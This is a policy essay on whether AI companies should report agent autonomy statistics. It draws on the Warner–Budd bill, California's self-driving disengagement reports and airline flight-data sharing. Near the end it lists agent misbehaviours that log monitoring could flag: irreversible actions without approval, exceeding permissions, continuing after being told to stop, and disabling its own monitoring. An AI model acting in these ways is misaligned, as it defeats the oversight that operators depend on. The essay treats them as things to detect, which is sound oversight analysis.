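The U.S. Senate bill, S.4476, would let two groups send the Department of Labor aggregate data on how people use AI. The first is companies that develop, deploy or offer an AI system available to consumers or businesses. The second is "enterprise customers", meaning businesses, government bodies and other institutions that use such a system under a negotiated contract. The bank in the earlier example could report its staff's use if it had negotiated its contract. The bill excludes systems that a company designs and markets mainly for internal use, so it would not cover research agents that an AI company builds only for its staff.

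The bill lists four kinds of data:

- how use divides among broad activities, such as writing, coding and research
- how that division varies by state or metropolitan area
- how it varies by adult age group
- how it changes over time

None of the items on the bill's list measures autonomy. The bill uses counts of "interactions" without defining the term, so a quick question about a programming error and a 45-minute agent run might each count as one coding interaction. The list is not exhaustive, so a company could also volunteer its intervention rate. However, rates from different companies would be comparable only if the department set a standard format.

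Companies could submit only data that are at least 91 days old. A submission on 5 December 2026 could cover activity up to 5 September, and a company's first submission could go back two years. The delay would make the figures less useful to competitors, but also to policymakers. *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, quotes Budd calling for "real-time data", which his bill would not provide.

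The bill would also bar companies from submitting personal information, performance data about a particular employer or customer, trade secrets, model weights, source code, and anything their contracts or published policies commit them to protect. This last exclusion could distort the results. If large banks negotiate strict confidentiality terms and small shops accept standard ones, the data will include the shops but omit much of the banks' use. A company could also write its future contracts to exclude whatever it preferred not to share.

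Submissions would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The department would combine them in a public online database and an annual report to Congress, neither of which could attribute data to a particular company. Without attribution, trends are harder to interpret. Suppose three companies each report 100 million interactions, 30% of them coding, and a fourth then joins with 100 million, 70% of them coding. The published coding share rises from 30% to 40%, even though no company's own share has changed. The department could avoid this by tracking a fixed group of companies, but a smaller group would make it easier to guess which company each figure came from.

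Federal agencies could not draw an adverse inference against a company that declined to take part, but the bill has no clause that stops them from using a company's submission against it. The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026 Section-by-section* (2026), also from Warner's office, describes a ban on adverse inferences from "participation", which sounds broader than the bill's own text. If companies share more when they feel protected, the sponsors should extend the protection to companies that submit data.

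The bill's only penalty is for knowingly and willfully misrepresenting data. If the Secretary of Labor determines that a company has done this, the department can ask a court for an injunction, which could require the company to stop or correct the misrepresentation. The bill sets no fine. It also gives the department no power to audit submissions, so officials might struggle to discover false figures.

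Senator Mark Warner's office lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the trade group Business Software Alliance and the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson among the bill's supporters. Not all of the bill's supporters want disclosure to remain voluntary. The head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, another supporter, called the bill a first step and said that lawmakers "cannot stop there". Warner had introduced the mandatory-reporting bill on AI layoffs with Hawley five months earlier.

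The U.S. Senate referred S.4476 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on 30 April 2026. Like other pending bills, it will lapse in January unless it passes first. One of the committee's panels held a hearing on workforce data in July, but Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that the panel's leaders used it to seek support for a different bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. That bill would encourage companies to share data on their adoption of AI voluntarily, and require employers to disclose when AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Carol Rogers, director of the Indiana Business Research Center, supported the bill but asked the committee to standardise definitions so that researchers could "compare apples to apples".

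### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Governments have already tried voluntary reporting on AI, though not of usage statistics. The largest international attempt grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has invited organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI to answer 39 questions about how they manage risk, and has published the answers.

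*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the first reporting cycle for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology. (Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings.) The OECD published 19 reports in May 2025 and had published 24 by late November. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States, and the organisations ranged from developers of large models to firms with fewer than ten employees. Some said the process helped them find gaps in their governance.

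The reports were much less useful for comparing companies. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which companies can later change or delete. Many organisations described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or other measures of how well their safeguards worked. It was often unclear whether a company had adopted a practice or only planned to.

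Some of the vagueness came from the questions, many of which asked only whether an organisation did something, with no request for details. But Bogen and colleagues also found that companies under intense public scrutiny could give less detail than others, even though they had the resources to answer fully, and refer readers to existing documents. The researchers recommend adding quantitative measures and minimum expectations for some answers, which would make the reports more like the standard statistics that advocates of mandatory reporting want.

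### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for documents each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

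The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed in July 2024 and so had much less time than the others, scored 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later.

The results for individual indicators are more revealing than the totals:

| Indicator | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
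|---|---|
| Reports its models' capabilities | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |
| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Every company published its models' capabilities, which helps sell the models. Evidence was scarcest where publishing it had little commercial value or could weaken security. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

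These scores measure published evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing any proof. The average of 53% therefore means that outsiders could not confirm many of the promises, not that companies broke almost half of them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what would count as fulfilling them, and that companies report what they have done, for instance after six months.

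Both programmes mainly asked companies to adopt or describe practices rather than report statistics, and neither offered the anonymity of the Warner–Budd bill. They are therefore weak evidence about whether companies would submit statistics under that protection. They are more useful for showing what happens when governments let companies decide how much detail to give, as companies now do when reporting on their agents.

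### What Anthropic would make mandatory

Anthropic supports voluntary reporting of workforce data but does not want all disclosure to be voluntary. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (July 2025) proposed a law for the largest developers, with possible thresholds of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require these companies to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, certify that they were following it, and release a system card, which summarises a model's safety tests and their results. They could redact trade secrets if they briefly explained each omission. The law would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, and an attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations,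 after giving the company 30 days to correct them.

None of the required disclosures covers usage. The catastrophic risks include serious harm from models that act autonomously against their developers' and users' intentions, but a company would report how it tests for that danger, not how independently its customers' agents work. Most system cards, like California's transparency reports, would also be published too early to include much usage data.

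Anthropic opposed rigid government standards because methods for evaluating models become outdated within months. That reasoning supports voluntary reporting of autonomy statistics. But Anthropic also wanted the law to require safety disclosures so that companies could not withdraw them as models became more powerful. They could do the same with autonomy statistics if reporting were voluntary.

By June 2026 the company wanted much stronger rules. It argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency alone was no longer enough. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also called for fines tied to companies' global revenue. Its support for the Workforce Transparency Act is therefore poor evidence that it prefers voluntary rules in general.

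### Selective disclosure

*Building trust in AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that presents Anthropic's approach, suggests that voluntary reports can establish a norm that other companies follow. Technology companies' early reports on government requests for user data became standard practice in the industry, and privacy tools that companies introduced voluntarily helped shape the EU's data protection law. Companies might publish only their flattering figures, but if they used a common structure, readers could compare the reports and more easily notice what was missing.

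Neither precedent fits agent statistics very well. Reports on government requests mainly show what governments do, whereas a high rate of blocked actions reflects on the company that publishes it. The privacy tools came before a binding law, so they support voluntary reporting more as preparation for a mandate than as a substitute for one. The article also presents the Hiroshima framework as a step towards comparable reports, but the framework's first cycle largely failed to produce them.

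Supporters can make a stronger reply by pointing to the Warner–Budd bill, whose database would not name companies. Companies choose their figures carefully because readers will judge them, and anonymity removes much of that pressure. A developer whose agents needed constant correction could submit its intervention rate without embarrassment.

But anonymity also removes the credit for taking part. Bogen and colleagues warn that companies hoping to build trust may lose interest in reporting if outsiders can't tell strong practices from weak ones. Even helping to design a scheme may not be enough of an incentive, since fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the Hiroshima framework went on to submit a report. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments favour companies with meaningful reports when awarding contracts or funding. The Warner–Budd bill might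 prevent federal agencies from doing this, because a preference for companies that report could amount to an adverse inference against those that don't.

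## The case against routine autonomy statistics

Sceptics of routine autonomy statistics think the debate should first settle whether the figures measure autonomy, then who should receive them. If run length and intervention rates don't track how independently agents work, they will mislead officials who receive them confidentially just as much as journalists who read them in public tables. The best evidence for this view comes from self-driving cars. For more than a decade, California required companies to report how often people took over from their test cars, but it dropped the requirement in April 2026.

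### How run length can fall as autonomy rises

Faster models, parallel subagents and an influx of new users can all shorten the typical run without anyone supervising agents more closely. Suppose a programmer uses an agent to convert 100 old files to a new format every month. In January, she gives it one file at a time, and each takes 30 minutes. By June, a new model works twice as fast, and she hands over ten files at once, which the agent divides among ten subagents.

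| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | 100 | 10 |
| Files handed over per turn | 1 | 10 |
| Run length | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Agent-hours, counting every subagent | 50 | 25 |
| Turns the programmer interrupts | 10% | 10% |
| Tool calls per turn | 40 | 400 |

By June, the programmer is handing over ten files before checking any of them, so a mistake that would have spoiled one file in January can now spoil ten. Run length and agent-hours have halved over the same period, and the interruption rate hasn't changed. Someone who saw only those three figures would probably conclude that the agent had become less independent.

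It isn't clear whether a higher or lower intervention rate is better. The rate can fall because agents do better work or because users pay less attention, and it can rise while agents are given more independence, as it did among Anthropic's experienced users.

### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) introduced annual disengagement reports in 2014 for companies with a permit to test self-driving cars. Each company had to state how many miles its cars had driven themselves on the state's public roads and describe each "disengagement". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take over.

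The DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports were not designed for comparing companies, but people still used them to do so, usually by miles driven per disengagement. The figures below come from Claims Journal (2020), The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) and Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

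| Miles per disengagement | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13,219 | 17,311 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | About 1,700 | 177,602 | 60,682 |
| Cruise | 12,221 | None reported | Robotaxi service closed |

Zoox's cars drove ten times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo's in 2023. But Zoox had only four disengagements that year, and a fifth would have cut its figure to about 142,000 miles.

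Cruise's report of no disengagements in 2 million driverless test miles is harder to take seriously. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had knocked her into its path, and California suspended the company's permits. Remote staff also helped Cruise's cars every four to five miles, according to Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* (2023). At that rate, they would have helped at least 400,000 times during the test miles.

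Companies counted disengagements differently. Harris reports in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* that Waymo's drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year. The company simulated what each car would have done without them and reported only the cases in which the car would have done something unsafe. For 2016, it reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles. If drivers had taken the wheel 5,000 times that year and Waymo had reported every case, its rate would have been about 40 times as high. Bosch, which drove just 983 miles, reported a rate more than 7,000 times Waymo's.

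Even the DMV described the reporting requirement inconsistently. The old regulation covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety, but the department's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules describes it as covering any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

Test routes also differed. Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, among hills and cable cars, while other companies also used suburbs and freeways, where people generally intervene less. Some companies were barely testing a complete driving system. Bryant Walker Smith, a professor at the University of South Carolina, told Harris that low mileage with many disengagements suggested that engineers were occasionally using a local car to collect data for a specific project. Agents vary at least as much in the work they do. Companies selling coding agents and travel-booking agents could have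 very different interruption rates even if they used the same model.

The reports also barely reflected the biggest change in the industry, the growth of driverless taxi services. Waymo's miles per disengagement rose by only 46% between 2019 and 2025. In early 2020 the company served about 1,500 users near Phoenix, usually with a safety driver in the car. By September 2025 it was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies didn't have to report disengagements in commercial service, so the rate covered only their test cars. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* puts passenger travel at nearly 5 million miles a month by then, roughly the distance all companies' test cars combined had driven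 in the whole 2024 reporting year.

### Gaming a published rate

Several people in the industry argued that publishing the rate made testing worse. Chris Urmson, then chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, said it created an "odd incentive" for test drivers, who might feel pressure not to take over. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, thought it was pushing companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, argued in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019) that companies might do unsafe things to meet a useless metric.

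These critics were more confident than their evidence warranted. Urmson described a pressure on drivers but gave no example of a driver hesitating, and Cruise kept testing in San Francisco despite the incentive Vogt complained about. In 2020 Waymo said the metric offered no relevant insight into its system's capabilities, but a year earlier it had promoted a 50% fall in its own rate (Waymo, 2019). Jim McPherson, a transportation lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the companies' objections were valid but others came across as "disingenuous".

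Still, the incentive is real, and an AI company would have easier ways to act on it. It could move the stop button into a menu, so users would interrupt fewer turns. It could have its agent pause for a trivial question every 20 minutes, splitting one long run into several short ones. An auditor checking for false reports would find nothing wrong, because every figure would be accurate.

### What California requires instead

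The DMV eventually agreed with the companies that disengagements were a poor measure of safety. It announced replacements for that measure in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also report crashes, whichever permit they hold.

| New report | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A malfunction stops the system from driving reliably, and a test driver takes over | Testing and commercial service |
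| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely | Testing and commercial service |
| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| Miles travelled | Distance driven autonomously | Testing and commercial service |

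This outcome supports the sceptics' view of intervention rates but not their view of routine statistics in general. California now requires more regular figures than before and has extended them to commercial service. Immobilisation reports fill a gap, since the DMV had previously learned about stalled robotaxis only from social media and the news.

The new measures mostly count what the car did rather than what a person chose to do. Hard braking should be the easiest to compare because sensors can measure it without human judgement. System failures are more open to dispute because a company must still decide whether its driver was responding to a malfunction or just being careful, and a similar judgement made the old reports unreliable.

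For agents, a similar approach would favour counts of specific events, such as actions that safeguards blocked or changes that staff had to reverse. These counts would also have weaknesses. For example, a company that loosened its safeguards would block fewer actions.

### Cost and better uses of effort

Trade secrets and compelled speech are mainly arguments against publication, but compiling figures takes the same work whether they go to a regulator or the public. That burden influenced California's decision. The car industry collectively opposed expanding disengagement reporting. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the DMV supported a switch to reporting system failures, which commenters had recommended to avoid "burdensome or resource intensive overreporting" of routine events. It also dropped a plan to make companies describe every factor contributing to each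 hard-braking event, because staff would have had to review the events by hand, but kept the measurements that software could produce.

Agent statistics show a similar split between simple totals and detailed explanations. If users interrupt a million turns in a quarter, a company can count them with a database query. Recording the cause of each interruption, at two minutes apiece, would take staff about 33,000 hours, or 64 people working full time for the whole quarter. A model could sort the causes far more cheaply, with some errors. Cost is therefore a strong objection to reporting detailed explanations of routine events but a weak one to reporting simple totals, at least for companies that already keep logs.

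Companies may also go elsewhere to avoid a reporting duty. Uber abandoned a pilot in San Francisco rather than apply for a testing permit, and tested in Arizona and Pennsylvania, which didn't require these reports. Arizona and Florida became centres for testing partly for the same reason. AI companies can move computing work more easily than car companies can move test fleets. A duty based on where an agent's customers are would be harder to escape than one based on where the agent runs.

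Sceptics would rather spend the effort on incident reports, audits and tests of what agents can do. The law firm Fenwick makes a similar distinction for cars in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, which treats collision data as clearly useful and disengagement data as much more questionable. Vogt suggested reviewing large volumes of raw video, and Urmson wanted the DMV to talk regularly with the companies.

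An investigation can reveal things that a rate can't. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. Federal investigators found that small rounding errors had made the driving system shut down less than 2.5 seconds before the crash. Pony.ai corrected the code and recalled the three affected vehicles. In a yearly total, the shutdown might have appeared as one more disengagement.

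But that investigation began only after a crash, and routine figures might reveal a problem earlier. California's new rules combine crash reports with routine figures and let the DMV request details of particular incidents.

### Reading several measures together

Supporters of routine statistics can accept most of these criticisms and still want the figures. When the DMV consulted on its new rules, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Feedback on Proposed Regulations for the Testing and Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) called for it to keep disengagement rates but publish them with rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilisations, all per mile travelled and under the same rules for test and commercial cars.

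The authority also found a basic flaw in the draft, which would have required permit applicants to report collisions over the previous 12 months but miles over the whole life of their earlier permit. Suppose a company drove 3 million miles under that permit, including 1 million in the past year, and had six collisions that year. Its true rate for the year is six per million miles, but dividing the figures reported under the draft would have given two.

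Reporting several measures would also help with the file-conversion example. Run length halved between January and June, but tool calls per turn rose tenfold. A regulator who saw both would at least know to ask what had changed. Total files or tool calls wouldn't have been enough, because the programmer converted 100 files in both months.

Standard definitions would deal with some of the other problems. Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive said of the disengagement reports in 2020 that "it comes down to standardization". The DMV now gives companies templates with a data dictionary that specifies the fields, formats and units they must use. A similar dictionary for AI agents could specify whether subagents' time counts separately and whether an approval is an intervention, but it couldn't make a coding agent's work comparable with a travel-booking agent's.

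Trends within one product are more useful than rankings of different products. Nuro, a delivery and robotaxi company, went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. The drop doesn't show whether its software got worse or its routes got harder, but it gives the DMV a good reason to ask. Trends can still mislead if the company changes its counting method or the product's users change, so they work better as a prompt for questions than as a basis for automatic penalties.

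The harder problem is dropping a measure that is no longer useful. California kept disengagement reports for almost 12 years, and replaced them more than six years after Vogt called them "woefully inadequate" for most purposes. Agents are changing too quickly for such a long delay. A reporting law could make each metric expire, perhaps after two years, unless the regulator showed how it had used the figures and chose to renew the metric.

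## What airline flight data shows about confidential reporting

Supporters of confidential reporting expect companies to share better data if nobody can publish it or use it to punish them. U.S. airlines have pooled data from routine flights on roughly these terms since 2007, and analysts have used it to correct some hazards before an accident happened. But records of close calls between helicopters and airliners near Washington built up for years before a collision there killed 67 people in January 2025.

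### From one recorder to a shared database

In flight data monitoring, recorders log readings such as speed and altitude throughout routine flights. AVweb's *FOQA* contrasts these automatic recordings with voluntary reports, which depend on what people notice and choose to disclose.

Software then searches the recordings for exceedances, which are departures from a set limit. According to *GM1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, guidance from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, a limit can come from the aircraft's flight manual, standard procedures or good airmanship. The airline typically chooses its core limits after assessing its most significant risks.

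Suppose the software flags 40 of an airline's 20,000 landings because the aircraft descended too fast, and 30 of the 40 were at one airport. To find the cause, analysts check the weather, read pilots' reports and perhaps talk to the crews. They might find that controllers at that airport keep aircraft high until late in the approach. Under the UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, the airline's safety manager passes such a finding to the manager responsible for the process, who should act within a reasonable time.

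The airline's rate is 20 fast descents per 10,000 landings, but it needs other airlines' figures to tell whether that is unusual. In the United States, it can compare its rate with the average for participating airlines through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). Airlines remove the names of crews and companies from their data before submitting it. If every airline has the same trouble at that airport, the approach procedure probably needs to change.

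### Voluntary in America, compulsory in Europe

The American version of flight data monitoring is called Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). Airlines and pilots resisted it at first. According to AVweb, they feared penalties from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits. Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004) cites the foundation's 1993 study, which described such programmes as one of the most powerful safety tools available but data protection as critical.

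The FAA addressed the first fear in its *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* rule (2001), which promised not to use data from an approved programme in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. In return, participating airlines must send the FAA aggregate data. FAA (2004) guidance confirms that running a programme and seeking approval for it are both voluntary, but only approved programmes get the protection. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) also protects information submitted to the agency against public release. Neither measure provides general immunity from lawsuits.

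ASIAS adds an independent operator, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. MITRE holds and analyses the data, and a board with members from government, airlines, manufacturers and unions oversees its use. According to ASIAS, each company still owns the data it submits, and no other participant can access it directly. An early design described by Melby (2009) went further by keeping flight records on servers at the airlines and pooling only the merged results.

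European airlines have less choice about whether to monitor flight data. The UK CAA's *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring-aeroplanes*, which Britain retained from EU law, requires a monitoring programme for aeroplanes with a maximum take-off mass above 27,000 kg. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, also requires monitoring for large aircraft.

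| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Must airlines monitor flights? | No | Yes, for aeroplanes above 27,000 kg |
| What protects the data? | Limits on FAA enforcement and on public release | The programme must be non-punitive and protect its sources |
| Must airlines share the data? | Aggregates go to the FAA if the airline has an approved programme; joining ASIAS is optional | The monitoring rule doesn't require it |

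The European rule shows that a government can make data collection compulsory and still protect the people and companies it covers. A law on agent statistics could do the same, but such a law can't guarantee that companies will use the data well. More than a decade after the EU mandate took effect, EASA's *ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) updated the guidance on monitoring to make the programmes more effective.

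### How much data protection produced

*FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2013) reports that ASIAS had grown from 11 member airlines in 2007 to 44 and was receiving some confidential safety data from 95% of airline operations.

Coverage of flight recordings was much lower. Only 24 of the 44 airlines supplied them, and they covered about 41% of operations. One airline captured 60% to 75% of its data each month because it had too few maintenance staff to download the rest. MITRE considered the sample large enough to represent airlines as a whole, but ASIAS had no recordings for some aircraft types that made 100,000 to 360,000 flights a year. Europe's mandate wouldn't have filled that gap, since the audit's examples are turboprops that weigh well under its 27,000 kg threshold.

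Legal protection may not explain most of the growth either. Airlines had been protected from enforcement since 2001. In 2009, after a fatal crash near Buffalo, the FAA publicly urged them to set up voluntary programmes, and some may have joined because of that pressure. By 2024 ASIAS had more than 250 participants, only 45 of them airlines, and recordings from more than 32 million flights.

Confidentiality also kept the data from people who wanted to use it. The FAA didn't let its own airline inspectors use confidential ASIAS data for oversight. In the auditors' survey, 74% of the inspectors and analysts who knew about ASIAS thought national trends from these programmes would improve their work. The FAA planned to give its flight standards staff access to trends in 2010 but postponed this to 2015. A later audit found that inspectors still lacked national trend information in 2021, according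 to HSToday.

### Whether sharing reduced accidents

MITRE's *Asia Pacific Nations Collaborate to Improve Aviation Safety* says that ASIAS "is credited with dramatically improving" the safety of American commercial aviation, but the dates make that hard to establish. According to ASIAS, a joint government and industry safety team reported in autumn 2007, when ASIAS began, that the fatal accident rate had fallen by 83%. ASIAS could not have caused that fall, though airlines' own monitoring programmes may have contributed.

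There is better evidence that shared data helped people find and fix particular hazards. An early ASIAS study of nuisance terrain warnings in Northern California helped identify other places with frequent warnings. In 2014 the safety team adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, with no earlier accident to prompt them. ASIAS analysis also supported a new, slightly angled approach to one of two neighbouring runways in Denver. The approach was introduced in 2022, after a decade of work, to reduce collision alerts between arriving aircraft.

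These cases don't show how many accidents the changes prevented, and accident counts may never show it. An airline that makes 500,000 flights a year and has one fatal accident per 10 million flights would average one every 20 years. If a programme halved the risk, the average would become one every 40 years, and nobody could detect that improvement within a decade. Counts of collision alerts or fast descents would change sooner, but a fall in them is only indirect evidence of fewer deaths.

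### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, a U.S. Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing everyone aboard both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates U.S. transportation accidents, formed a separate group to establish what earlier data had shown. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) told the board that the first counts conflicted with later ones and that a close encounter had no standard definition.

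The figures below come from the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Some systems may have recorded the same events.

| Record | Close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | 85, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26, January 2011 to August 2023 | FAA air traffic organisation and ASIAS |
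| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA air traffic organisation and ASIAS |
| Reports to NASA's confidential system | 33, 1988 to 2024 | The public, with names removed |
| Collision-avoidance commands in flight recordings | 78, 2021 to 2024 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA air traffic organisation and ASIAS |
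| Army near-miss reports | None, October 2019 to February 2025 | The Army |

The radar count includes many encounters in which pilots could see each other and were keeping a safe distance. But in 85 of the 15,214 encounters, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

Each organisation involved had a different part of this record. The Army didn't take part in ASIAS and had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data. On the stretch of route where the collision happened, 49% of helicopter flights in a 13-month sample exceeded the altitude limit at least once. PSA reviewed its own data and the ASIAS dashboards, which ran three to six months behind, but had no access to the FAA's radar-based measures. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures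 after it found out, which suggests that wider sharing could have reduced the risk.

The FAA's air traffic organisation had most of the data but missed the danger. Its software flagged 874 potentially risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but reviewers, who focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule, classified none as a near midair collision. Nobody routinely added up the radar data. After a near miss in 2013, local controllers spent years asking to move or remove the helicopter route, but the FAA didn't adopt their proposals.

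A routine safety statistic could even have been reassuring. Airliners near the airport received 13.9 collision-avoidance commands per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the equipment suppresses these commands below 900 feet during descent, where aircraft about to land come closest to the helicopters. Agent statistics could have a similar gap. If users turn off permission requests for an agent's riskiest work, the number of refused requests will fall for the work where refusals matter most.

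The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the placement of the route and the FAA's failure to review data and act on recommendations among the causes. It lists the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor, so secrecy was not the main reason for inaction. Some records were already public, including a pilot's April 2024 report to NASA's reporting system about a helicopter roughly 300 feet below an airliner on its approach. But the 33 public reports averaged about one a year, while the radar data showed 390 encounters a month. The NTSB now wants the FAA to set an objective definition of a close encounter and publish a database of these encounters. Outsiders could then spot a dangerous route even if the FAA missed it again.

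The records also raise doubts about whether protection produces fuller reports. Controllers filed about two close-call reports a year under a voluntary system that shielded them from discipline, and about eight a year under the mandatory system. The systems covered different periods and used different criteria, and a controller who had filed a mandatory report may have seen no need to file a voluntary one too. A retired safety specialist also told investigators that staff had failed to file some required reports. Both systems recorded far fewer encounters than radar did, partly because people don't notice every close pass.

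### A similar system for agents

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, written by contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others. The proposal cites NASA's aviation reporting system as an example. Organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses confidentially, and the exchange would notify those affected, look for repeated failures and publish guidance. Members would have four business days to report an incident, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

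The exchange would collect accounts of things that went wrong, whereas flight data monitoring also examines flights that seemed to go well. To copy that part, companies would have to run the same checks across all their agents' activity logs. Software could flag an agent that:

- took an irreversible action, such as deleting records, without the required approval
- tried to use an account or system outside its permissions
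- continued working after a person or a monitor told it to stop
- changed or disabled its own monitoring

If a bank's agents ran 50,000 sessions in a month and the software flagged 25 in which an agent tried to exceed its permissions, the rate would be 5 per 10,000. Analysts would read the logs of those sessions to see whether the agents had misbehaved or the bank had set the permissions too tightly. The bank could also compare its rate with the average for other companies using agents for similar work.

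Choosing an intermediary is harder. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, argues that NASA's system works because NASA is public, has no commercial stake and doesn't regulate pilots. He points out that the proposed exchange has no equivalent to NASA, because its participating organisations would be in charge and governments would only observe. He would keep individual reports confidential but publish the lessons by default.

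The federal AI standards centre would come closest to NASA's role, as long as it had no power to punish companies. But the main bills in Congress would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which also houses the centre, and companies might not trust the two to stay separate. METR has the technical skill and has already seen internal data from Anthropic, but an intermediary would need the same access at every company. The intermediary could leave the logs on each company's servers, as ASIAS once did with flight data, and collect only the results of agreed calculations.

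### Where the comparison breaks down

Two airlines that fly the same model of aircraft can apply the same speed limit from its flight manual, but agents have no equivalent manual. Deleting a thousand files may be routine for an agent that clears out old backups and disastrous for one that manages medical records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that new capabilities can appear after release and cause unanticipated kinds of incident. Any list of events to flag would therefore need frequent revision.

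The number of participants would also be a problem for a similar scheme covering AI agents. Forty-five airlines are few enough to meet regularly but too many for one to work out another's figures from an average. Far more organisations than that deploy agents, so most would probably stay outside a voluntary scheme. The leading developers, by contrast, are too few. If only three supplied data, any two could combine their figures and subtract them from the total to find the third's.

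Airlines also know that other people will see a crash. Investigators can recover the flight recorders and compare their data with radar records, which the airlines don't control. Justin Philip Flores, a reader who responded to Accascina on CircleID, noted that an AI oversight body relying on volunteered evidence has no such independent source. An agent can copy data or introduce a subtle bug without anyone outside the company noticing, so a company that conceals an event has less reason to expect to be found out.

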